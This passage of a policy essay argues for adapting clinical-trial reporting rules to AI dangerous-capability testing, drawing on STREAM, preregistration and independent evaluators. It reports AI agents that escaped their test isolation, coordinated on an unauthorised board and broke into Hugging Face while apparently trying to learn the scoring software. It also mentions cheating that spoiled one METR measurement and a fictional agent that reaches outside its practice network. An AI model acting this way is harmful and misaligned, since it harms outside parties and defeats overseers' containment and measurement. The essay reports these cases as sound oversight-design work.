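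### Late results, even with a regulator

Even with the FDA behind the American law requiring trial results to be reported, sponsors often fail to comply. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked 4,209 trials whose results were due under the law. Sponsors had reported results for 1,722 (41%) within the one-year deadline and for 2,686 (64%) at any time. The median reporting time was 424 days.

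European sponsors did no better under an earlier set of rules. Goldacre, DeVito and colleagues (2018) found that 49.5% of the 7,274 trials with results due on the EU's register had reported them. Companies had reported results for 68% of their trials, while universities, hospitals and other non-commercial sponsors had done so for 11%.

The FDA can seek a penalty of more than $10,000 a day from a sponsor that ignores a formal notice. It sent its first notice to the drug company Acceleron in April 2021, more than 13 years after Congress passed the law. By then it had sent over 40 preliminary letters but had not fined anyone.

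The FDA's approval decision doesn't enforce the reporting deadline. A company must give the FDA its data to sell a drug, but it can win approval and still be late with a registry entry. Many university trials never lead to an application at all. Companies have a better reporting record than universities, perhaps because they will need the agency again, or because they tend to have more staff for the paperwork. DeVito and colleagues found that sponsors with many trials complied far more often than those with few, which fits either explanation.

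Drug companies' promises also lose force once a drug is on sale. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs the FDA approved in 2008, which found that after five years the companies had fulfilled 26 of their 85 commitments (31%) to carry out further studies. AI Now finds that the FDA's influence is strongest just before a product enters the market and drops significantly afterwards. This is an argument for making AI developers hand over their full record before release, while they still want something in return.

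The mandate is useful even though enforcement is weak. DeVito and colleagues could calculate the 41% figure because the registry listed the trials whose results were due. An outsider can tell whether an AI developer published a model report on time, but can't work out what share of its tests the report includes.

### Whether outside evaluators can hold the full record

AI has no FDA, so independent evaluators are the obvious substitute. METR has tested models for several developers and reviewed their arguments. In October 2025 it published an assessment of Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 might sabotage its operators. METR broadly agreed that the risk was very low but criticised parts of the reasoning. A review like this can expose a bad argument, as an FDA review might. But the reviewer starts from the developer's report, so a test the developer left out may never come up.

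Evaluators also can't always publish freely. METR disclosed that its August 2025 report on GPT-5 needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff before publication, because OpenAI had given METR sensitive information. An FDA reviewer doesn't need a drug company's permission to criticise its trial.

Anthropic's framework would solve part of this. The evaluator would see the unredacted reports, test the developer's most capable models, and state in a public review whether the redactions were appropriate and whether it disagrees with the conclusions. The developer generally couldn't restrict what the evaluator publishes, except for confidential information.

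The framework also addresses "evaluator shopping", in which a developer looks for the least demanding evaluator. Suppose each evaluator independently has a 20% chance of approving a weak assessment. A developer that can quietly approach five of them has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8^5) of finding one that approves. If a government agency assigns one at random, as Anthropic suggests for high-stakes cases, the chance stays at 20%.

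Embedded evaluators, who work inside the company with access like an employee's, could see more. They might learn of tests that nobody wrote up, which is what worries Carpenter and Ezell most about private testing. Amodei wants the law to require embedded evaluators, and InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Anthropic already works with evaluators who have access inside the company. For now, such access depends on the company's consent. Amodei argues that even one company going back on its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public.

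Illinois's 2026 transparency law, SB 315, includes independent audits of developers, which California and New York left out of their laws. An auditor backed by law has a stronger position than an evaluator invited by the developer. But an audit that checks only whether a developer followed its own framework won't catch a weak framework, so the auditor would also need to see the tests that the framework didn't call for.

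None of these arrangements yet does what the FDA's archive did for Turner, whose team could use it years later to compare drugs from several companies and find forgotten trials. Under Anthropic's framework, evaluators could read confidential information but not copy or retain it, so the record would stay with the developer. That is a sensible protection against theft, since the record might include working attack methods. But a researcher in 2036 would have to ask developers what they had left out of their 2026 reports.

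A government body could keep such an archive, as the FDA does, with the security that dangerous material needs. Anthropic says a public agency should ideally be able to do the evaluators' work itself and might eventually replace them. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks government assessment could be faster than building a private industry of assessors from nothing, since there are only about five frontier laboratories. An archive of five companies' tests would be far smaller than the FDA's, which covers thousands of drugs.

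## Which trial-reporting rules still work for AI

Turner's team could count the missing antidepressant trials because the FDA had a complete list of the trials. Neither California nor New York requires AI developers to list the dangerous-capability tests they plan to run, so nobody outside the company can tell when a result is missing.

Requiring such a list is one of eight rules that lawmakers could copy from clinical trial law and practice. Each rule relies on some feature of clinical trials, and it should work for AI if dangerous-capability assessments share that feature. Otherwise, lawmakers have to change the rule or drop it.

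| Rule for trials | What it relies on | Do AI assessments have this? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the outcomes beforehand | Researchers know what they will measure | Yes for tests and scoring, no for prompts and tools | Altered: the list may grow, with a date on each addition |
| State which results would change the judgement | The decision depends on a few numbers | Partly, since developers weigh many kinds of evidence | Altered: published conditions guide the decision but don't bind it |
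| Report every listed outcome | A complete list, and results that are safe to publish | Yes, apart from hazardous details | Carries over, with attestation for those details |
| Use standard fields | Trials resemble one another | Only within each kind of test | Carries over for human uplift trials, new fields for other tests |
| Report within a year of the last measurement | The product stays the same | No | Doesn't carry over: the report is due at release instead |
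| Keep a dated log of changes | Changes are few | Yes for tests and scoring, no for prompts and tools | Carries over for tests and scoring, with a summary for the rest |
| Report harms to participants | Harm falls on known people whom researchers follow | Only in human uplift trials | Altered: report whatever the model did outside the test's limits |
| Penalise sponsors that don't comply | An official can prove the breach | Yes for missing or false entries, no for a weak search | Carries over for missing, late or false entries |

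### A list that can grow

AI testers can name each test in advance, along with the threat it relates to, the number of questions or attempts, the scoring rule and the model checkpoint. They can't name all the prompts and tools in advance, because they find some of them through trial and error.

*PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues, 2026) proposes a form of preregistration that allows for this. In its six phases, testers set their goals, design the tests and write a plan, which they lodge in a time-stamped repository, then collect the data, analyse it and draw conclusions. They may keep the plan private or show it only to selected outsiders. They may also change it or do exploratory work outside it, but their final report has to explain every departure. Two of the ten authors work at the European Commission's AI Office, though the protocol isn't official policy.

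*Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling* proposes a similar compromise for people who build statistical models to make predictions. They often try many kinds of model, so having to pick one in advance can be needlessly restrictive. Instead, they would first answer questions that they can settle before looking for patterns in the data.

American sponsors have 21 days after enrolling the first participant to register a trial. That would be far too long for AI, because a model can answer a set of questions in an hour. Given even one day, a developer could run every test and list only those that went well, so developers have to list their tests before the first run.

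The start of AI testing is also harder to date. A hospital and a volunteer both know when the first enrolment happened, but developers test checkpoints privately throughout training. Carro and colleagues suggest specifying in advance which tests will check progress during development and which will be run on the final model. A legal duty could cover the tests of the final model, and an outside reviewer could check the developer's server logs for earlier runs.

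Few people seem to preregister AI tests so far. *Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) reviews 52 papers on how to test AI and proposes a framework for reporting the results, which includes preregistration at three points. People who build a test should register a design plan, people who run it should register an analysis plan and pass checks that outsiders can verify, and they should commit beforehand to what they will report. The team's public database has a field for a preregistration link, but it was empty for all 635 benchmarks.

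That result doesn't prove that none of the testers had a plan. The database draws mostly on public leaderboards and existing documents, which may not mention one, and most of its benchmarks don't concern dangerous capabilities. *PRML tamper-evident pre-commitment for AI evaluation claims*, a funding pitch for a way of recording test plans so that later edits show, offers another explanation, that people keep asking for preregistration but lack a way to check it. That explanation clearly helps the pitch's case for funding. A published hash of the plan would already show later edits, so a lack of technology is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

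### Results that would change the verdict

A sponsor's statistical plan sets out what will count as success, such as the margin in a non-inferiority trial. The FDA then decides whether the drug is good enough to sell. An AI developer makes both judgements about its own model, so it has more need to commit to its criteria in advance.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help with chemical or biological weapons. One criterion requires a model report to give the scores that would be strong evidence for or against a dangerous capability, and to state whether the developer chose them before or after running the test. In the paper's invented example, a developer registers that a score below 60% on laboratory troubleshooting questions would rule out expert-level skill, because science undergraduates reach 60%. A higher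 score would be weak evidence of the skill and would call for more tests.

Under another criterion, the report has to describe the evidence that would have changed its overall conclusion. In the example for this one, the developer tells the British and American government testers beforehand that it will raise the model's risk level if at least three of these five conditions hold:

- The model beats the average human expert on two or more benchmarks.
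- It raises novices' success by at least 30 percentage points.
- Testers get past its safeguards in at least 40% of attempts.
- Internal testing finds a major increase in threat in four or more scenarios.
- More than half of an expert panel thinks that the model needs stronger safeguards.

This list is much better than nothing, but it also shows how a preset rule can go wrong. A model that raised novices' success by 60 points and met one other condition would stay at the lower risk level. Counting conditions treats them as equally important, but a single strong result may be enough to show danger. So a developer should also name any result that would be enough on its own to raise the risk level.

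STREAM doesn't require preregistration. A report gets full credit on the relevant criteria if it states whether the developer registered its interpretation, even if it did not. Developers may also change their interpretation later if they acknowledge the change. This is reasonable for a voluntary standard because it rewards honesty and lets readers draw their own conclusions. A law would have to go further, since a company could otherwise comply indefinitely by admitting that it had no plan.

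Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, suggest that developers publicly register an indicative set of results that would signal a substantially higher risk than expected. The set would not be binding, because testers are still learning how much weight to give each kind of evidence. A developer that met its own conditions and still released the model as low-risk would have to explain why in public. That is a weaker constraint than an FDA refusal, but OpenAI's 2025 conclusion that its models were only "on the cusp" of helping novices was not checked against any such conditions.

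### A result for every listed test

The American trial mandate applies even if the sponsor stops a trial early. AI developers could follow the same rule. If a team abandons a test because the software broke or the graders disagreed, the report should include the test, the reason and any scores already recorded. METR did this voluntarily when cheating ruined its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Carro and colleagues examined recent system cards from some of the largest developers and found very little about why the developers chose the tests they reported, or whether they had run others. With a dated list of all the tests run, a reader could check for unreported ones in a few minutes.

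If a developer leaves out a result, readers usually can't find it elsewhere. Ghosh and colleagues' database has 49,865 pairs of a model and a benchmark, and for 98.2% of them only one party had published a result. Where several organisations reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the team's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 groups, so a score from someone else may not match the developer's.

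Some results are too dangerous to publish in full. STREAM lets a developer omit sensitive details without losing credit if it confirms that it gave them to an independent party, which then provides an attestation. The test itself must still appear in the report. Otherwise, a developer could hide an embarrassing result by calling it hazardous.

### STREAM's six groups of fields

The trial registry's form also suits human uplift trials, but a test that puts a set of questions to a model has no participants to count. STREAM supplies reporting fields for this kind of test. McCaslin and colleagues developed its 28 criteria, in six groups, after consulting 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies.

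| Group | Criteria | What the report should contain |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The attacker and weapon the test relates to, scores that would show or rule out the capability, and an example question with an answer |
| Construction, grading and scoring | 9 | Number and format of questions, who wrote and checked the answer key, who or what graded the answers, and how often graders agreed |
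| Elicitation | 3 | Exact model versions, which safeguards were on, and the prompts, tools, further training and computing limits |
| Model performance | 3 | Average or best scores, uncertainty, number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline | 5 | Human scores, with the people's qualifications and working conditions, or another comparison and a reason for using it |
| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion and its evidence, what would have changed it, expected progress, time allowed for considering the results, and disagreements |

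Each criterion has a minimum version worth half a point and a fuller version worth a whole point. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report insufficient for independent scrutiny unless it fully satisfies every applicable criterion. The information also has to be in the report itself. For example, a developer can't rely on a benchmark's original paper to supply the human scores, because readers might never look there.

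The trial registry doesn't cover a company's reasoning or internal disagreements, because the FDA judges the drug. A drug reviewer could also discover disagreements by questioning the company. AI developers judge their own models, so readers need to see both the reasoning and the disagreements.

Some criteria deal with errors that a summary would hide. OpenAI's report on its o1 model included two chemical and biological tests on which the version with safeguards scored higher than the version without. Training the model not to refuse may have damaged its abilities. If so, a developer that tested only the version without safeguards would have underestimated what the model could do. McCaslin and colleagues also warn that if developers compare each model only with earlier ones, the acceptable level can ratchet upwards, much as biocreep lowers the standard for drugs.

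STREAM covers only question sets and similar benchmarks about chemical and biological weapons. McCaslin and colleagues think it would be fairly easy to extend to cyberattacks or AI research, but uplift trials and expert probing need further criteria. The standard measures only how well a developer reports its tests, so a report of a bad test can meet every criterion if it gives readers enough information to see that the test is bad.

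### Three model reports against the standard

In October 2025, Reed and colleagues used STREAM to score three reports from that spring, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose reports that were among the most detailed available. For most tests, two of the three scorers judged the report separately, then all three settled any disagreements. They also sent their judgements to the companies for comment. All three scorers had helped write STREAM, so they weren't neutral about its importance. The reports came out before the standard, so the developers couldn't have followed it.

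STREAM has 28 criteria, but some are alternatives, such as those for human and automated graders, so Reed and colleagues counted 23. Sixteen of these were partly met by at least one report for at least one test, and eight were fully met. Reports met fewer criteria on individual tests. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one test and 8 of 22 for another. The Claude report's best result for a single test was 11 of 23, and the Gemini report's was 5 of 19.

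No report even partly met the other seven criteria. Reed and colleagues single out three of them:

- an example question from the test,
- full details of elicitation, and
- conditions that would have falsified the developer's conclusion.

Trial sponsors must disclose much of the equivalent information when they file their protocol and statistical plan. This difference between trial and AI disclosure matters most for negative findings.

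Developers may have had reasons for the omissions. An example question could reveal something dangerous or end up in training data, and elicitation methods have commercial value. Reed and colleagues reply that a developer can black out the name of a pathogen, that publishing one question does little to contaminate a test, and that a third party can check the elicitation. The first two answers seem right. Whether the third is adequate depends on who the third party is and how much it sees.

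A missing explanation can mislead readers. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, which suggests no progress. It had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. The test's designers, SecureBio, later recommended a harder version in which the model has to identify every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI stated which version it had used, and SecureBio hadn't yet made its recommendation. But readers had no warning that the easier version might not show a difference between the two models.

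Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores to the six Gemini results that Google had published without them. Gemini beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the others. The comparison isn't exact because the experts took a harder version of the virology test. Even so, the added scores change the impression Google's chart gives, and Google could have found them in published papers.

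Three reports from one season can't represent current practice, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed. Ghosh and colleagues' 2026 figures are newer and cover far more tests, but they address the more basic question of whether the public record includes the settings needed to rerun a test, such as the limit on answer length. At least one of these settings was missing for 96.5% of results. In 180 cases where both the developer and an outsider had published results for the same model and benchmark, outsiders reported 16.6% of the basic settings and developers reported none.

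### A deadline at release, and a log of changes

AI models change too quickly for a one-year reporting deadline. The extra time trial sponsors can get to report results while they seek approval doesn't suit AI either, because an AI developer has no approval decision to wait for and may already have millions of users.

Making the report due at release, as California does, may lead AI testers to do less testing so that they can finish before launch. The medical deadline doesn't create this pressure, because a trial sponsor has a year after the last measurement to report. To address the problem, STREAM has developers state how long the relevant staff had to consider the results before release. McCaslin and colleagues write that in some past releases they had only hours or days. Readers will be more suspicious of the conclusions if staff had two days than if they had two weeks.

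Release can't be the only deadline for reporting results, because some tests, such as an uplift trial that lasts for months, won't finish in time. The developer could list the trial as pending on release day and publish the results within a fixed period after its last session, as a drug sponsor does. A model that the developer only uses internally needs a deadline too, which could run from the end of testing.

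Testers see results as they test, so a log of changes has to record what they knew as well as when they acted. Each entry should give the date, the change, the reason, and whether anyone had already seen relevant results.

A public log of every prompt would be too long for anyone to read, since testers may change prompts hundreds of times in a week, and the prompts that work are dangerous to publish. The public log can cover changes to the tests, scoring rules and conditions, and the report can give the total number of attempts. The rest belongs in a private record. Carro and colleagues suggest using a versioning system such as GitHub, which programmers use to track changes to code and which stores each version automatically.

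### Harm during the tests

The registry's table of harms covers trial participants. Sponsors must report serious adverse events whether or not anyone thinks the treatment caused them. They can do this because they know who the participants are and ask about their health.

The medical rule applies directly to human uplift trials in a laboratory, where participants can hurt themselves. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that an ethics board review such studies. Other capability tests have no participants to harm, but the model may hurt someone outside the test.

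In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought their main aim was to learn how the test's scoring software worked.

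The attack on Hugging Face took place from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its technical report on the incident. A duty to report incidents would have achieved nothing before then, because OpenAI didn't know it had one to report. Trial researchers check for side effects at every patient visit, and AI testers need an equivalent, such as a record of every connection a model makes outside its test environment.

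The registry's 5% threshold for minor harms doesn't fit AI, because a single break-in matters even if it happens in one run out of 10,000. Developers should report every case in which a model gets outside the limits of a test, even if it causes no damage, without first deciding whether the model or a careless engineer was to blame. The medical rule about cause exists so that the sponsor doesn't make this judgement alone.

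Reporting deadlines also make sense for AI. The FDA's 15-day limit for reporting serious and unexpected side effects also applies during trials, and it drops to seven days if the reaction was fatal or life-threatening. California has a 15-day limit for reporting AI incidents, but a break-in that injures nobody doesn't clearly count as an incident under its definitions. None of STREAM's 28 criteria covers harm during testing, which is the clearest gap in the standard.

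A developer should count real incidents as results when it judges a model's risk, even though they were never on the list of tests. Agents that break into a real company have shown more hacking ability than a score on a practice network could.

### What to penalise

The trial mandate has penalties because officials can prove breaches. Once an AI developer has published a list, anyone can see when a result is missing or late, and an auditor with access to the records can prove that an entry is false. Penalties for these breaches therefore work for AI too. So does the public notice that NIH attaches to a trial's entry when the sponsor hasn't complied, which costs almost nothing and reaches the people who read the results.

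Whether testers searched hard enough for a dangerous capability is a matter of judgement, so fines for weak elicitation would lead to long disputes between experts. Lawmakers could instead require developers to state their testing effort and budget, and penalise false statements about them. They shouldn't penalise declared changes to the test plan, because a company that expected a fine for every change would write a vague plan and stop logging changes.

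American agencies can also withhold grant money from funded researchers who haven't reported. The large AI developers don't depend on research grants, so this penalty has no direct equivalent. Fines are small next to the revenue from a new model, so barring a developer's next release, as Anthropic has proposed, would probably have more effect.

### An invented release

A fictional company, Alder, plans to release its model Alder 4 on 15 September. On 3 August, before running any of the final tests, it publishes a list:

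1. 150 laboratory troubleshooting questions. A score below 60%, the level of science undergraduates, would be evidence against a dangerous skill.
2. 40 tasks in which the model writes a laboratory protocol, graded by three biologists.
3. 30 attempts to take over a practice computer network, with an older model as a positive control.
4. 200 hours of expert probing by eight specialists.
5. A human uplift trial with 120 novices, ending on 30 November, with results due by 28 February.

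Alder adds that it will treat the model as high-risk if the version without safeguards takes over the network even once, or if most of the specialists think it would help a novice make a weapon. It files the full plan, including the questions and threat scenarios, with a government body and publishes a hash of the document.

Over the next four weeks, Alder adds these entries to its public log:

| Date | Change | Had the team seen results? |
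|---|---|---|
| 12 August | The model failed all 30 attempts on the network. The older model, which had succeeded in half of its earlier attempts, failed ten times in a row. The team found that a tool was cutting off long outputs, fixed it, and scheduled 30 more attempts. | Yes |
| 19 August | A specialist noticed that the model was unusually good at explaining why cell cultures fail. The team added a test with 50 questions on this. | Yes |
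| 24 August | An agent connected to a computer outside the practice network. The team stopped the run and told the owner. | Not applicable |
| 28 August | The team abandoned the protocol-writing test because the graders disagreed too often. | Yes |

If the older model still had its 50% success rate, the chance of it failing ten times in a row would be less than one in a thousand, so the team knew the test was broken. After the repair, Alder 4 took over the network in 2 of 30 attempts. At that rate, an attacker who tried 20 times would have about a 75% chance of succeeding at least once. Without the older model as a control, Alder could have truthfully published "no successes in 30 attempts" from the broken test.

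One of the conditions from 3 August now holds. Some of Alder's staff argue that the model looks more dangerous than it is because the practice network has no defenders. They may be right, and the report includes their argument, but they knew the network had no defenders when they wrote the condition. Alder treats the model as high-risk, adds safeguards and tests the model with them in place.

The public report of 15 September covers six tests: four with results, one the team abandoned and one still running. It includes both sets of network attempts, the human scores, the hours the testers spent, the incident of 24 August, and the eleven days staff had to consider the results. A reader can check it against the list and the log without any technical knowledge.

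The sealed record contains the prompts, the transcripts of all 60 network attempts and a description of the flaw that let the agent out. An outside reviewer confirms that it matches the public report and checks the server logs to see whether anyone ran the listed tests on the final model before 3 August.

Alder could still have cheated by trying many tests on an earlier checkpoint in July and leaving out the ones that went badly. A reviewer who saw only the August logs wouldn't notice. For the reviewer to catch this, Alder would also have to disclose its development tests or give the reviewer access to the earlier logs. The altered rules make this kind of selection harder and riskier, but they can't prevent it while the developer runs the tests on its own computers.

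### Urgent tests, box-ticking and easy lists

According to Carro and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute uses preregistration to speed up its work while maintaining quality, though some people worry that it would slow down urgent testing. Writing a plan forces a team to settle questions that it would otherwise argue about halfway through. Carro and colleagues also allow a quick first version that testers revise later. Under the altered rules, a team that learns of a new jailbreak can add a dated line to the list and start testing at once.

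Legal duties would probably take more time than the planning does. If a company could be penalized for an error in the list, its lawyers would want to read every line before it went out. Protecting declared changes from penalties and letting testers file urgent additions privately, then publish them a few days later, would reduce the delay, but the process would still be slower than having no rule.

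Box-ticking is a more serious worry. Goldacre's team found that journals often publish undeclared changes to outcomes even after endorsing a reporting standard. McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent superficial compliance with STREAM by replacing vague questions with specific ones. For instance, a report has to give the qualifications of the people who wrote the answer key, not just describe "how the test was developed". They also had five people score two real reports using a late draft of STREAM, and then clarified the criteria.

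Specific questions make empty answers easier to spot, but someone has to look. Ghosh and colleagues chose not to give grades or pass marks, and their website shows undisclosed fields next to the disclosed ones. EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards*, the page where they publish the records, includes the principle that "silence about a safety benchmark is itself information." Without grades, developers aren't tempted to chase a score, but a company that doesn't mind visible gaps can ignore them. Both this approach and scores like Reed's are better than a legal form that nobody reads, though scores put more pressure on developers and give them more reason to game the criteria.

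Easy tests can be the most reassuring kind, though critics also expect companies to list only those. A model that fails questions most undergraduates can answer probably lacks the skill. A developer that wants a negative finding would do better to choose very hard tests, which even a dangerous model might fail, or tests with little connection to a real threat. STREAM's fields help readers spot such tests. If human experts also fail a test, the model's failure means little, and if the developer can't explain in the report how the test relates to an attack, readers can discount it.

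Comparing developers' reports also helps reveal omitted tests. All three reports that Reed and colleagues scored included a version of SecureBio's virology test. If a company left out a test that all its competitors used, readers would have an obvious reason to ask why.

A regulator could also choose some of the tests itself. *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, describes a way to do this that also checks the developer's judgement. An administrator selects the tests, and the developer has to predict the model's results without running them. If the predictions are poor, the regulator could require more thorough testing. A company that had explored its model thoroughly should predict better than one that had run only a few convenient tests. A developer might still predict well on ordinary tests and miss a rare dangerous ability, so the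 administrator would need to include tests of the abilities that matter most.
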